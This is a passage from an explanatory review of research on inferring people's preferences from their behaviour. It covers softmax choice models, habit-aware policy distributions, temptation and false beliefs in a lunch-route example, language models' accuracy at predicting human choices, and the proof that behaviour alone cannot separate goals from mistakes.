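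When the robot learned the laptop task from one person's demonstration, LESS gave more consistent answers with samples of 10, 30 and 100 movements. The difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage in the table task, but in the third task the two methods differed only with 1,000 movements.

Softmax became the more consistent method when all 12 people's demonstrations were pooled. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few of the 12 demonstrations will usually fall where the sample is sparse, and those few largely determine softmax's answer. Its answers would then be stable but not necessarily representative of the group. They say they can't tell which method was more accurate because nobody knew the participants' exact rewards.

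### Learning similarity from choices

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that choices between two options are not enough to learn which options are near-copies, in a model where utilities are normally distributed across people and may be correlated. If people like three routes equally on average, every pair splits 50–50, whether or not two of the routes are near-copies. But if people choose among all three at once, the third route gets about 1/2 when the other two are near-copies and 1/3 when all three are unrelated. Choices among three options are enough to identify the whole model, apart from the unit and zero point of utility.

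In one simulation with strongly correlated utilities, a model trained on three-way choices predicted 79% of a person's new choices from that person's ranking of four other options. Softmax predicted 50%, which is chance. The gain was small on real data. On one set of sushi rankings, the model's typical accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for softmax, and the two models tied on most of the film ratings.

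Similarity mattered more in deciding what to offer. When used to choose the best menu of two kinds of sushi, softmax selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. The correlated model selected ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which tends to appeal to people who don't care for tuna. More people found their favourite on the correlated model's menu.

Near-copies can distort the ranking of options even when people compare only two at a time, if those people disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard way of learning a reward from comparisons of chatbot answers ranks each answer by its average win rate against the others in the dataset. Suppose three descriptions of Paris emphasise art, romance and food. Art beats romance 60% of the time and food 55%, while romance beats food 80%. Romance has the highest average, at 60% against 57.5% for art. If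 the dataset gains a near-copy of the romance answer, which ties with the original, romance falls to 56.7% and art rises to 58.3%, so art overtakes romance even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues saw this kind of reversal when they added near-copies to a dataset of Paris descriptions. A language model had judged the descriptions while playing three types of reader. To fix the problem, they weight each answer by the share of possible answers that are closer to it than to any other in the dataset, so near-copies split one weight between them. This kept the learned rewards roughly constant. But they also prove that no method can reliably recover a population's average reward from comparisons of two answers when people's preferences differ, so a stable reward may still be wrong.

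### The same mistake every day

Softmax also assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake today doesn't change the chance of the same mistake tomorrow. If a person has a 10% chance of taking the worse of two routes each day, the probability that she takes it five days in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if nine people in ten always take the better route and one in ten always takes the worse one out of habit, the probability that a randomly chosen person makes the mistake five days in a row is 1 in 10.

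Whether errors are assumed to be independent has a large effect on inferred preferences. Say an observer starts with even odds about which of two routes is better for a person, and sees her take route A five times. If errors are independent, each trip multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and after five trips they are 59,049 to 1. If she follows a fixed routine, the first trip makes the odds 9 to 1 and the other four add nothing, because she would have repeated her route either way. An observer who wrongly assumes independence would therefore be almost certain that A is better after what is effectively one observation.

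Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, replace the repeated random draws of softmax with one draw per person. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. In their model each person draws a policy once, with

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy),

and keeps it. The observer starts from this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. If she takes route A four days in a row, the observer comes to expect route A on the fifth, even knowing that route B is shorter. Softmax with the same known reward would go on predicting route B with undiminished confidence.

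A second parameter, α, sets how consistent the model assumes people are before it accounts for reward. At α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan mostly use, seeing someone take one of two actions once raises the probability that they repeat it from 50% to 86%. At α = 1, it rises to 67%. As α grows without limit, the probability approaches 50% and the choices become independent.

### Predicting players of Overcooked

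Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. There are too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network to turn a random string of 1,000 numbers into a policy. Training favoured policies that scored well and differed from one another. They then simulated games with 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network to predict each player's next action from the earlier ones. The second network thus learned what habits a reasonably competent player might have without any data from human players.

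The test used recordings of people playing together in three kitchens, in games of about three minutes. Softmax predicted their actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players. In each kitchen, a player sometimes kept making the same poor move. The policy distribution came to predict that move, while softmax kept predicting a different one.

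Softmax did poorly partly because people so often did nothing. Most recorded actions were "stay", so a model could do well by predicting "stay" nearly every time. For this reason, a version of the policy distribution with no information about the reward looked almost as good as the full one, but it did badly once Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out. Softmax improved without them, but the full policy distribution still beat it. A better-tuned softmax might have come closer, because Laidlaw and Dragan didn't fit β to people's actions. They set it to 10 for both models, the noisiest setting at which simulated players still scored.

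Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI partners to cook alongside each kind of simulated player. They tested these partners with a network that stood in for a human by imitating recorded play. Partners trained with the policy distribution scored higher in all three kitchens than those trained with softmax. Partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did about as well as partners that couldn't, which is surprising because the policy distribution's main advantage is learning someone's habits. They suspect that partners with memory were harder to train.

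### From habits to preferences

In all these tests the observer already knew the reward, which came from delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan leave unknown rewards to later work, but argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward from behaviour either. This is a good argument against softmax but weaker support for the policy distribution, because a model can predict behaviour well even when the inferred reward is wrong. For example, someone who has taken route A every day will probably take it tomorrow, whether she likes it or is stuck in a habit. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a very small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward, although under further assumptions the reward error shrinks as the model error does.

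The policy distribution should change which observations count as new evidence. If a person's routines at different junctions are independent, the first observation at each of five junctions multiplies the odds by 9, but repeat observations at the same junction leave the odds unchanged. This does not hold if a single habit, such as always turning right, governs her choices at all five junctions.

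Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, calls the policy distribution promising but takes the simpler approach of letting β vary between situations. This can represent someone who is careful at one junction and careless at the next, but not someone who habitually takes the worse of two routes, because softmax gives the worse route at most a 50% chance unless β is negative.

Cundy and Filan came closest to testing whether modelling habits helps recover preferences. They simulated a taxi driver on a small grid and used models to infer from his trips which roads he liked. A driver who knows the way to his workplace, for example, might reach a landmark beside it by driving to work first and doubling back. A model that was given the driver's routines stayed accurate where a standard softmax model failed, and it kept an advantage when given only a rough idea of the possible routines.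 However, the simulated driver planned exactly as the model assumed, and a real driver might not.

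## Inferring temptation and false beliefs from a walk to lunch

A habit pushes a person towards the same option every time, but a tempted person can prefer one option when she is across town and another at the shop door. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model for inferring what such a person wants when she may also be wrong about which shops are open.

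The example is a walk to lunch across a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly nearer the start, and D2 is beside the shortest route to the cafe.

Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, but turns off just before she gets there and eats at D2, a donut shop. A constant preference for either donuts or the cafe is hard to square with this, because another donut shop, D1, was closer and she had nearly reached the cafe. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the cafe. Evans and colleagues suggest that both women prefer the cafe and find donuts hard to resist, but only Beth anticipates the temptation.

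### Why nearby rewards win

The model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the 30th day comes.

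At k = 1, she changes her mind when the smaller payment is nine days away and both are worth 10. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never switch, because each extra day would shrink a payment by the same fraction.

The same reversal can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose donuts have a utility of 10 and the cafe has a utility of 18, k = 1, delays are counted in steps, and there is no random error.

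| Plan | Steps before eating | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donuts at D1 | 6 | 1.43 |
| Donuts at D2 | 7 | 1.25 |
| Cafe by the short route | 8 | 2.00 |
| Cafe by the long route | 10 | 1.64 |

The short route to the cafe looks best from the starting point. But at the door of D2, donuts are worth 10 and the cafe, one step further, is worth 18/2 = 9.

Alice is what economists call naive. She sets out for the cafe expecting to walk past D2, but goes in. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her future choices correctly. She knows the short route would end in donuts, so she takes the long one. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to D1, since she would end up with donuts either way and D1 is nearer.

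### Two forecasts of the same person

Evans and colleagues put both types into one recursive formula. The expected utility of taking action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ is the state she reaches next and a′ is what she expects to do there. She chooses by softmax over these expected utilities. Call this choice rule C(s, d). The two types differ only in how they forecast a′:

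- The naive person forecasts with C(s′, d + 1), as though her future self will see the options from as far away as she does now.
- The sophisticated person forecasts with C(s′, 0), as though her future self will see them up close.

At the start of the walk, Alice imagines the door of D2 seven steps ahead. She compares donuts at 10/8 = 1.25 with the cafe at 18/9 = 2 and expects to keep walking. Beth uses the values she will have at the door, 10 for donuts and 9 for the cafe, and expects to go in. On arrival both women choose according to C(s, 0) and go in, so only Beth's forecast is right. Beth is as impatient as Alice, so her foresight helps her avoid the donuts only if another route avoids D2.

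### What a detour can mean

The observer can infer limits on Beth's preferences from her route. If donuts still have a utility of 10 and k = 1, the cafe's utility must be below 20, or she could have resisted the donuts and taken the short route. It must also be above about 15.7, or D1 would have been better than the long walk. If k is 2, the upper limit rises to 30, because stronger temptation can overcome a stronger preference for the cafe. Her route therefore limits the possible combinations of k and the cafe's utility but doesn't determine either value.

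The observer doesn't know k, though, or whether Beth is sophisticated, or what she believes. So the model infers everything together:

P(U, beliefs, type, k, β | route) ∝ P(route | U, beliefs, type, k, β) × P(U, beliefs, type, k, β).

The type can be naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Evans and colleagues gave each unknown a uniform prior between fixed limits and calculated the posterior over a grid of values. They wrote the planner as a short program and used a general algorithm to invert it, so a researcher can add another bias by editing the program.

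Suppose the long route goes past the noodle shop, which is closed today. Beth may have taken it to avoid donuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe. She may also have taken it through random error, in which case β is low and we can infer little about any of her preferences from the route.

The observer's inference about whether Beth likes noodles depends on what she believed about the shop. If she was confident that it was open, her route is good evidence that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, her liking for noodles could not have affected her route, so the observer learns nothing about whether she likes them.

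### Donuts twice and the cafe once

In one example, Evans and colleagues give the model data on three of one person's lunches. She eats donuts twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to her preferring the cafe. A model without temptation infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of her later choices are vague.

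One lunch can outweigh two because the three are not equally informative. The donut lunches have different maps, with a closed road and a donut shop in a new place. If a closed road leaves no route that avoids the temptation, a sophisticated cafe lover goes to the nearest donut shop, just as a donut lover would. But a donut lover has no reason to take a long detour to the cafe. The 0.59 rises if the observer starts out thinking very noisy behaviour is unlikely, because noise is the main alternative explanation of the detour.

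Evans and colleagues then showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54% said she preferred the cafe. They present this as agreement with the model's 59% confidence that she did, but the 54% is a share of people and doesn't measure how confident each person was. If all 50 had been 59% sure, all 50 could have said she preferred the cafe.

The 54% is also only 27 of 50 people, and guessing would produce about 25. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of error of 7 points, which is already wide enough to include an even split, and the usual formula for a sample of 50 gives about 14 points. The result is better evidence against the simpler theory that people count choices and name the most frequent one, because nearly everyone should then have answered donuts.

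### Explaining a single lunch

In the other two experiments, people explained a single walk. In the first, 120 people each saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two lunches that suggested the walker preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Temptation got the highest ratings for Alice's route and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth's, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a longer walk.

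In the second experiment, people saw no earlier lunches and did not know whether the walker was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences were now more common than those based on temptation. People suggested, for example, that Alice didn't know about D1 or liked D2 more, and that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop.

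The model also assigned a higher probability to these explanations because temptation fits the routes only within a narrow range of utilities. If the observer initially assumes that the cafe's utility is between 0 and 40, temptation fits only between 15.7 and 20, about 11% of that range. A noodle lover with a false belief would take the detour for any sufficiently high utility of noodles.

Evans and colleagues report that, for each route, the model's three best kinds of explanation out of four matched the participants'. This is a weak test, because the two only had to match on which explanation ranked last. Comparing the two experiments is more useful. People explained the same routes differently once they knew what the walker knew and where she usually ate, so an observer who wants to detect temptation should look for that kind of background first.

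### Human judges as the standard

In all three experiments, Evans and colleagues measured the model's success by whether it agreed with human judges. They did not check its inferences against the preferences of people who had actually walked to lunch. They assume that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations, and they list finding another standard as a priority for later work.

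There is some reason to doubt that assumption. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) draws on an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues in which participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of candies by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. For instance, choosing that candy over a bundle of two others suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over one other. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule.

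So people can interpret choices almost exactly as a softmax observer would. That would be a good method if people chose that way, but Faro and Rottenstreich, whom Liu and colleagues cite, found that people predict others' choices between gambles to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. Human judges may therefore share a mistake with the model they are supposed to check. Participants in the lunch experiments did mention temptation, though, perhaps because an odd route, unlike an ordinary choice of candy, calls for an explanation.

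The lunch worlds are also tiny, with a handful of restaurants, and Evans and colleagues chose the possible biases in advance. If Beth took the long route to avoid a former boyfriend, the model would have to attribute her choice to temptation, a false belief, an ordinary preference or noise. Later researchers have simulated naive and sophisticated planners to test methods for learning biases that are not listed in advance.

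The model also assumes that the undiscounted total is what Alice really prefers, and that discounting is a flaw in her planning. Evans and colleagues motivate this with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. The assumption is natural in that case because the smoker regrets smoking. But Alice might not regret the donuts, and the observer can't tell from her route alone whether her wishes at the start of the walk or at the shop door should count.

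### Language models as observers

People already describe a friend's behaviour to chatbots and ask what the friend wants. Liu and colleagues tested five language models from 2024 on the candy task. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4o produced rankings that correlated with people's at 0.97, or 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of candies. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 for candies and 0.51 for shocks.

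The same models did much worse at predicting what people do. Liu and colleagues tested them on 9,831 choices between gambles, using records of people's real decisions. GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what the people had chosen.

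An observer can therefore agree with people about what a choice reveals and still be wrong about how people choose. But we can't tell from the 0.48 how much of the departure is systematic, since random error would also lower it. The two tasks also used different kinds of choice, and people may be fairly sensible about candy but less so about gambles. If so, it would not be a mistake to read candy choices as rational.

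*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test much closer to the walk to lunch. A character stands beside a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both, and the character may be wrong about the contents. GPT-4o had to infer from the character's choice what he believed, what he liked, or both.

The researchers then translated every situation into a choice between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. An observer with a general grasp of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should give matching answers in both versions. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 across the two, but its joint inferences about beliefs and desires correlated at only 0.39, and its inferences about desires at 0.18. Some of the mismatch could be reasonable, because a long wait and a walk across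 a room are not equally inconvenient, but 0.18 is still very low for inferences about desires.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether language models infer preferences from uninformative choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies had equal value and that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 of the other. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like. Both models still favoured a guaranteed payment more when it was in the supposedly preferred currency. However, the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages the reader to look for a preference.

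### Tests of newer models

Those studies used models that are now about two years old. *CogGym* (Ying et al., 2026) compared 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 with human participants in 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, including reasoning about other minds. Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. On the text-only experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. The average answers of one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

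*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on records of people playing economic games. The best of them, Claude Opus 5, was off by an average of 17.7 points on a 0-to-100 scale when it predicted a person's next move from their earlier rounds. Across nine tasks, its predictions varied only about half as much as people's real answers. Some narrowing is expected because the safest guess about an unfamiliar person is close to the average, but a simulated crowd would therefore look more uniform than a real one.

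One of the games directly tests whether a player expects too much rationality from others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players would all pick 0, but real players don't, so picking 0 usually loses. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) surveys earlier studies in which language models came closer to the perfectly rational answer than people did. In Huang and colleagues' version, played against records of human players, no model won more than 17% of its sessions.

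A model that performs a task well may still be bad at predicting how people perform it. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models, built to make quick decisions, on a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. Among the open models in their standard settings, the most accurate sorter was worse than a uniform guess at predicting human choices. The best predictor was a model that its developers had trained on human behaviour.

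None of these results shows how well a 2026 model would recover Beth's preferences. Ying and colleagues compare models with human judgements, so the problem with human judges applies to their results too. Huang and colleagues compare models with what people did next, which a model can predict without inferring what those people wanted.

The lunch model can consider only the biases its designers listed, so language models might be more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), for example, a language model proposes what a person might prefer and estimates how likely each preference makes the observed actions, and Bayes' rule then combines the estimates. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give sensible explanations of observed choices, and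 uses such explanations to improve preference learning in experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people). But a sensible explanation can still be wrong. Beth might have taken her detour because she thought the noodle shop was open or because she was keeping away from the donuts, and these explanations imply different things about where to take her for lunch.

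## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

In the lunch model, Beth's detour could come only from flaws the designers had listed in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such a list, data alone cannot reveal both a person's flaws and their wants. If any flaw is possible, any set of wants can explain any behaviour.

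One model describes a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner takes in a reward function and returns a policy, π, which states what the person does in every situation. An explanation of her behaviour is any pair for which p(R) = π. The model assumes the observer already knows π completely, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so watching her for longer would add no information.

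For any reward function and any policy π, some planner maps that reward function to π, because a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the office worker drinks tea every morning and coffee every afternoon, and there are no other situations or drinks. If each drink's reward in each situation can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four possible policies to each reward function. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners assign the policy of tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. An observer who initially treats all planners as equally likely, regardless of what the worker wants, therefore learns nothing about what she wants from her choices.

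Here are five explanations that fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | Morning reward (tea, coffee) | Afternoon reward (tea, coffee) | How she chooses | What a colleague should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Best drink in the morning, worst when tired in the afternoon | Tea both times |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Same routine whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest reward | Tea, then coffee |
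| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest reward | Coffee, then tea |
| Sensible, negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worst drink in the morning, best in the afternoon | Coffee both times |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. Under the greedy explanation, for example, she only wants to do whatever she does. Any of the four possible combinations of drinks could be the right one for her colleague to bring, depending on which explanation is true.

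Hedging doesn't solve the colleague's problem either. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, so the woman loses at most 2 if both drinks are wrong. She might always get 1 from tea and 0 from coffee, or always the reverse. Each drink the colleague brings gives a reward of 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so two drinks give a total of 2 across both cases. The right drinks would give 2 in each case, or 4 in total. The losses in the two cases therefore add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, which is half the worst possible loss. If the colleague tosses a coin for each drink, the average loss is never more than 1, though both drinks could still be wrong.

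The shortfall is called regret, and the general result is that for any policy π′ the helper follows,

max over R of Reg(π′, R) ≥ ½ × max over π″ and R of Reg(π″, R).

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had proved this bound for an AI system that receives a faulty reward signal, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), where Armstrong and Mindermann presented their work, pointed out that a completely unknown planner plays the same role as a completely unknown fault. The reviewer thought Armstrong and Mindermann's main new contribution was the result about simplicity.

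This ambiguity is more serious than utility's lack of a fixed unit, because changing the unit doesn't change which drink she prefers. Some ambiguity remains even when the planner is known, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can then determine the reward up to a constant. If the planner could be anything, no number of environments is enough to determine the reward.

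### Why simplicity does not help

Most of the explanations in the table look absurd, and scientists usually get rid of absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. A common prior then halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length.

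Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit her behaviour. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" makes it a program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few more instructions turn the behaviour into a degenerate explanation. For the indifferent one, set every reward to 0 and have the planner return the behaviour regardless. For the greedy one, give a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and add a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. For the anti-greedy one, also put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.
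3. If these additions take at most c bits, each degenerate explanation is at most c bits longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

Any explanation of a person's behaviour as a planner p pursuing a reward R, including the sensible one, has a counterpart with both signs reversed. The negated planner, −p, reverses the sign of every reward it is given and then does what p would do. Given −R, it therefore behaves exactly as p does given R. The counterpart adds only two minus signs, so an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what we think is about as simple as the one we believe.

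Other measures of simplicity seem to have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalise the indifferent explanation, which takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself. It doesn't penalise the other two much either, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the indifferent explanation, whose rewards are all 0, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated may not help either, because an explanation that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others could meet that requirement.

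### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are close to the shortest, but not that they are shorter than the sensible one. If c is 100 bits and the sensible explanation is the shortest of all, a degenerate one could be 100 bits longer. The prior would then make the degenerate one 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and simplicity would be enough to identify the sensible explanation.

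Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the claim that sensible explanations are considerably longer than degenerate ones, which they present as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible explanation must contain a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a degenerate explanation must reproduce the same prices, so this detail makes every explanation longer. The sensible one is longer than the degenerate one only if it needs extra information to identify which part of each price is a mistake.

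Their better argument is that people draw the line between wants and mistakes in different places. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If behaviour doesn't settle where the line goes, someone has to add that information, which makes the explanation longer. But people may disagree because some of them are wrong. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might also already separate her wants from her mistakes. If her brain works out what she wants and then makes errors in pursuing it, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour could do the same.

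They also point out, though not as proof, that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Simplicity is still useful in physics because physicists can set up new starting conditions and check whether the same laws hold. An observer can't give a person new wants to see what her planner does with them, unless the observer already knows something she wants, such as money.

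The result also depends on the programming language. If a language encodes the sensible explanation as the single symbol "0", no other explanation is simpler. Such a language wouldn't help the observer, because its designer must already have known what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude these languages by requiring that the conversions above take only a few bits, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The NIPS reviewer asked for an upper limit on the number of bits, since the result becomes weaker as that number grows.

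The result about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Instructions to maximise and to minimise are about equally long, and which is a bit or two shorter depends on the language. Even a difference of three bits would give odds of only 8 to 1, and these could favour the wrong explanation. So even if the conjecture is false and simplicity rules out the degenerate explanations, simplicity gives little reason to believe that a person wants tea rather than wants to avoid it.

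### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without a theorem. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thought even this version was still wide open.

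Christiano argues that accuracy is the wrong target. Machine-learning researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI system imitate her. It would bring the office worker coffee in the afternoon because that is what she would have bought. To do better than she does, the system needs a model of her mistakes to identify which parts of her behaviour it should not copy. Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He expected such a model to be at least as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

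He also does not expect the answer to come from studying what the brain is for. The most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what the observer was looking for. Cognitive scientists might also conclude that the question has no definite answer.

Christiano thinks that simple error models are good enough in narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. This seems right, and it explains why people can predict taxi routes despite the theorem. The theorem's practical importance depends on how far a helper intends to depart from what the person would have done anyway.

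Experiments can help separate goals from mistakes if the observer first makes some assumptions. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study an AI system that sees a user's choices but not their results. Suppose a user chooses between two study methods that work 80% and 40% of the time, but she mistakes half of her failures for successes, so the methods seem to her to work 90% and 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose methods really worked 90% and 70% of the time would choose in exactly the same way, so the system could never use their choices to tell the two users apart.

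Confirmation bias is different, because the more a user expects success, the fewer failures she notices. If the system makes her favourite method fail many times in a row, she gives up on it if she is unbiased and carries on if she is biased. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the user is confident enough at the start, an observer can tell the two cases apart with arbitrarily small error after a limited run of failures. The same test can fail when the distortion doesn't depend on her expectations. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

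This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would respond to every such experiment. Biechy and colleagues can identify the bias because they assume that both users want successes and choose by the same rule. Without that assumption, enjoyment could also explain why someone sticks with a failing study method.

### Assumptions that people share

People can often work out what someone else wants, even though behaviour alone cannot settle the question. They often agree with one another about it, and the person concerned often confirms that they are right. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong argues that people can do this because they have similar built-in ways of interpreting behaviour. If two observers and the office worker herself all interpret her afternoon coffee in the same way, they will agree that it is a slip. That agreement depends on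 their shared assumptions, so it does not show that her behaviour was enough to establish whether the coffee was a slip.

Armstrong expects these shared assumptions to work best in familiar situations and among people from similar cultures. Programmers also build these assumptions into AI systems without anyone noticing. For example, a programmer who builds a clickbait detector must collect headlines that people click on but wouldn't really want to read. The clicks alone don't show which headlines those are, so the programmer relies on their own judgement. Armstrong doesn't object to this, but warns that such a detector may work badly in new situations or for people whose judgements differ from the programmer's.

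Armstrong calls an assumption normative if it distinguishes between explanations that predict the same behaviour. No observation can confirm or refute it, so in his view it becomes part of the definition of what the person wants. *Normative assumptions* explores one candidate, the assumption that people's expressions of regret are sincere. For example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the iPhone. An observer with no assumptions can treat her words only as more behaviour, but one who takes them as sincere can conclude that she prefers the sword.

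Even this doesn't rule out a planner that always does the opposite of what she wants. She might want the sword and also want to lie about it, but fail at lying. The observer could then give her a chance to influence which gift she gets. If she tries to get the sword and says afterwards that she wanted it, the contrary explanation has to account for both her actions and her words. For example, she might pursue gifts sensibly but always fail at lying. Explanations like this become more complicated as evidence accumulates, so simplicity finally becomes useful for choosing between explanations.

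People aren't always sincere about what they like. Someone may tell her grandmother that she loves the iPhone just to be polite. The observer therefore needs a theory of when to believe her, and if that theory is complicated, it again becomes hard to tell her wants from her mistakes. Armstrong suggests asking people when such statements are likely to be genuine, but then the observer has to trust those answers.

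Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step referred to, could tell whether she relied on the cards or on his manner, and so which explanation was right. Working out what the steps refer to in a human brain is itself a hard problem.

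How much the observer can learn depends on the strength of the assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still finding out what she likes. If the observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the option she settles on reveals her best one, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes each option. If the observer also assumes that she makes softmax choices with a known β, based on estimates that converge on the truth, the observer can recover all the rewards after fixing their zero point. Both assumptions exclude a person who permanently settles on the wrong drink, so an observer who makes either one will mistake a lasting habit for a preference.

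Researchers usually assume a planner, but some train on examples where they already know the reward, as Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do in *Supervised Reward Inference*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour allowing only errors that make sense for someone with limited time and computing power, which is also a normative assumption. They defend it partly because it treats people as trying to act for good reasons, so that their preferences are what they would act on if they were more thoughtful and better informed. Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical of a related idea, that biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They say it would be extremely difficult to apply, and that it depends on the false assumption that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

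### Whether there is one utility function to find

So far the observer has been looking for a single reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that human motivation can always be represented this way. In their example, someone is choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good.

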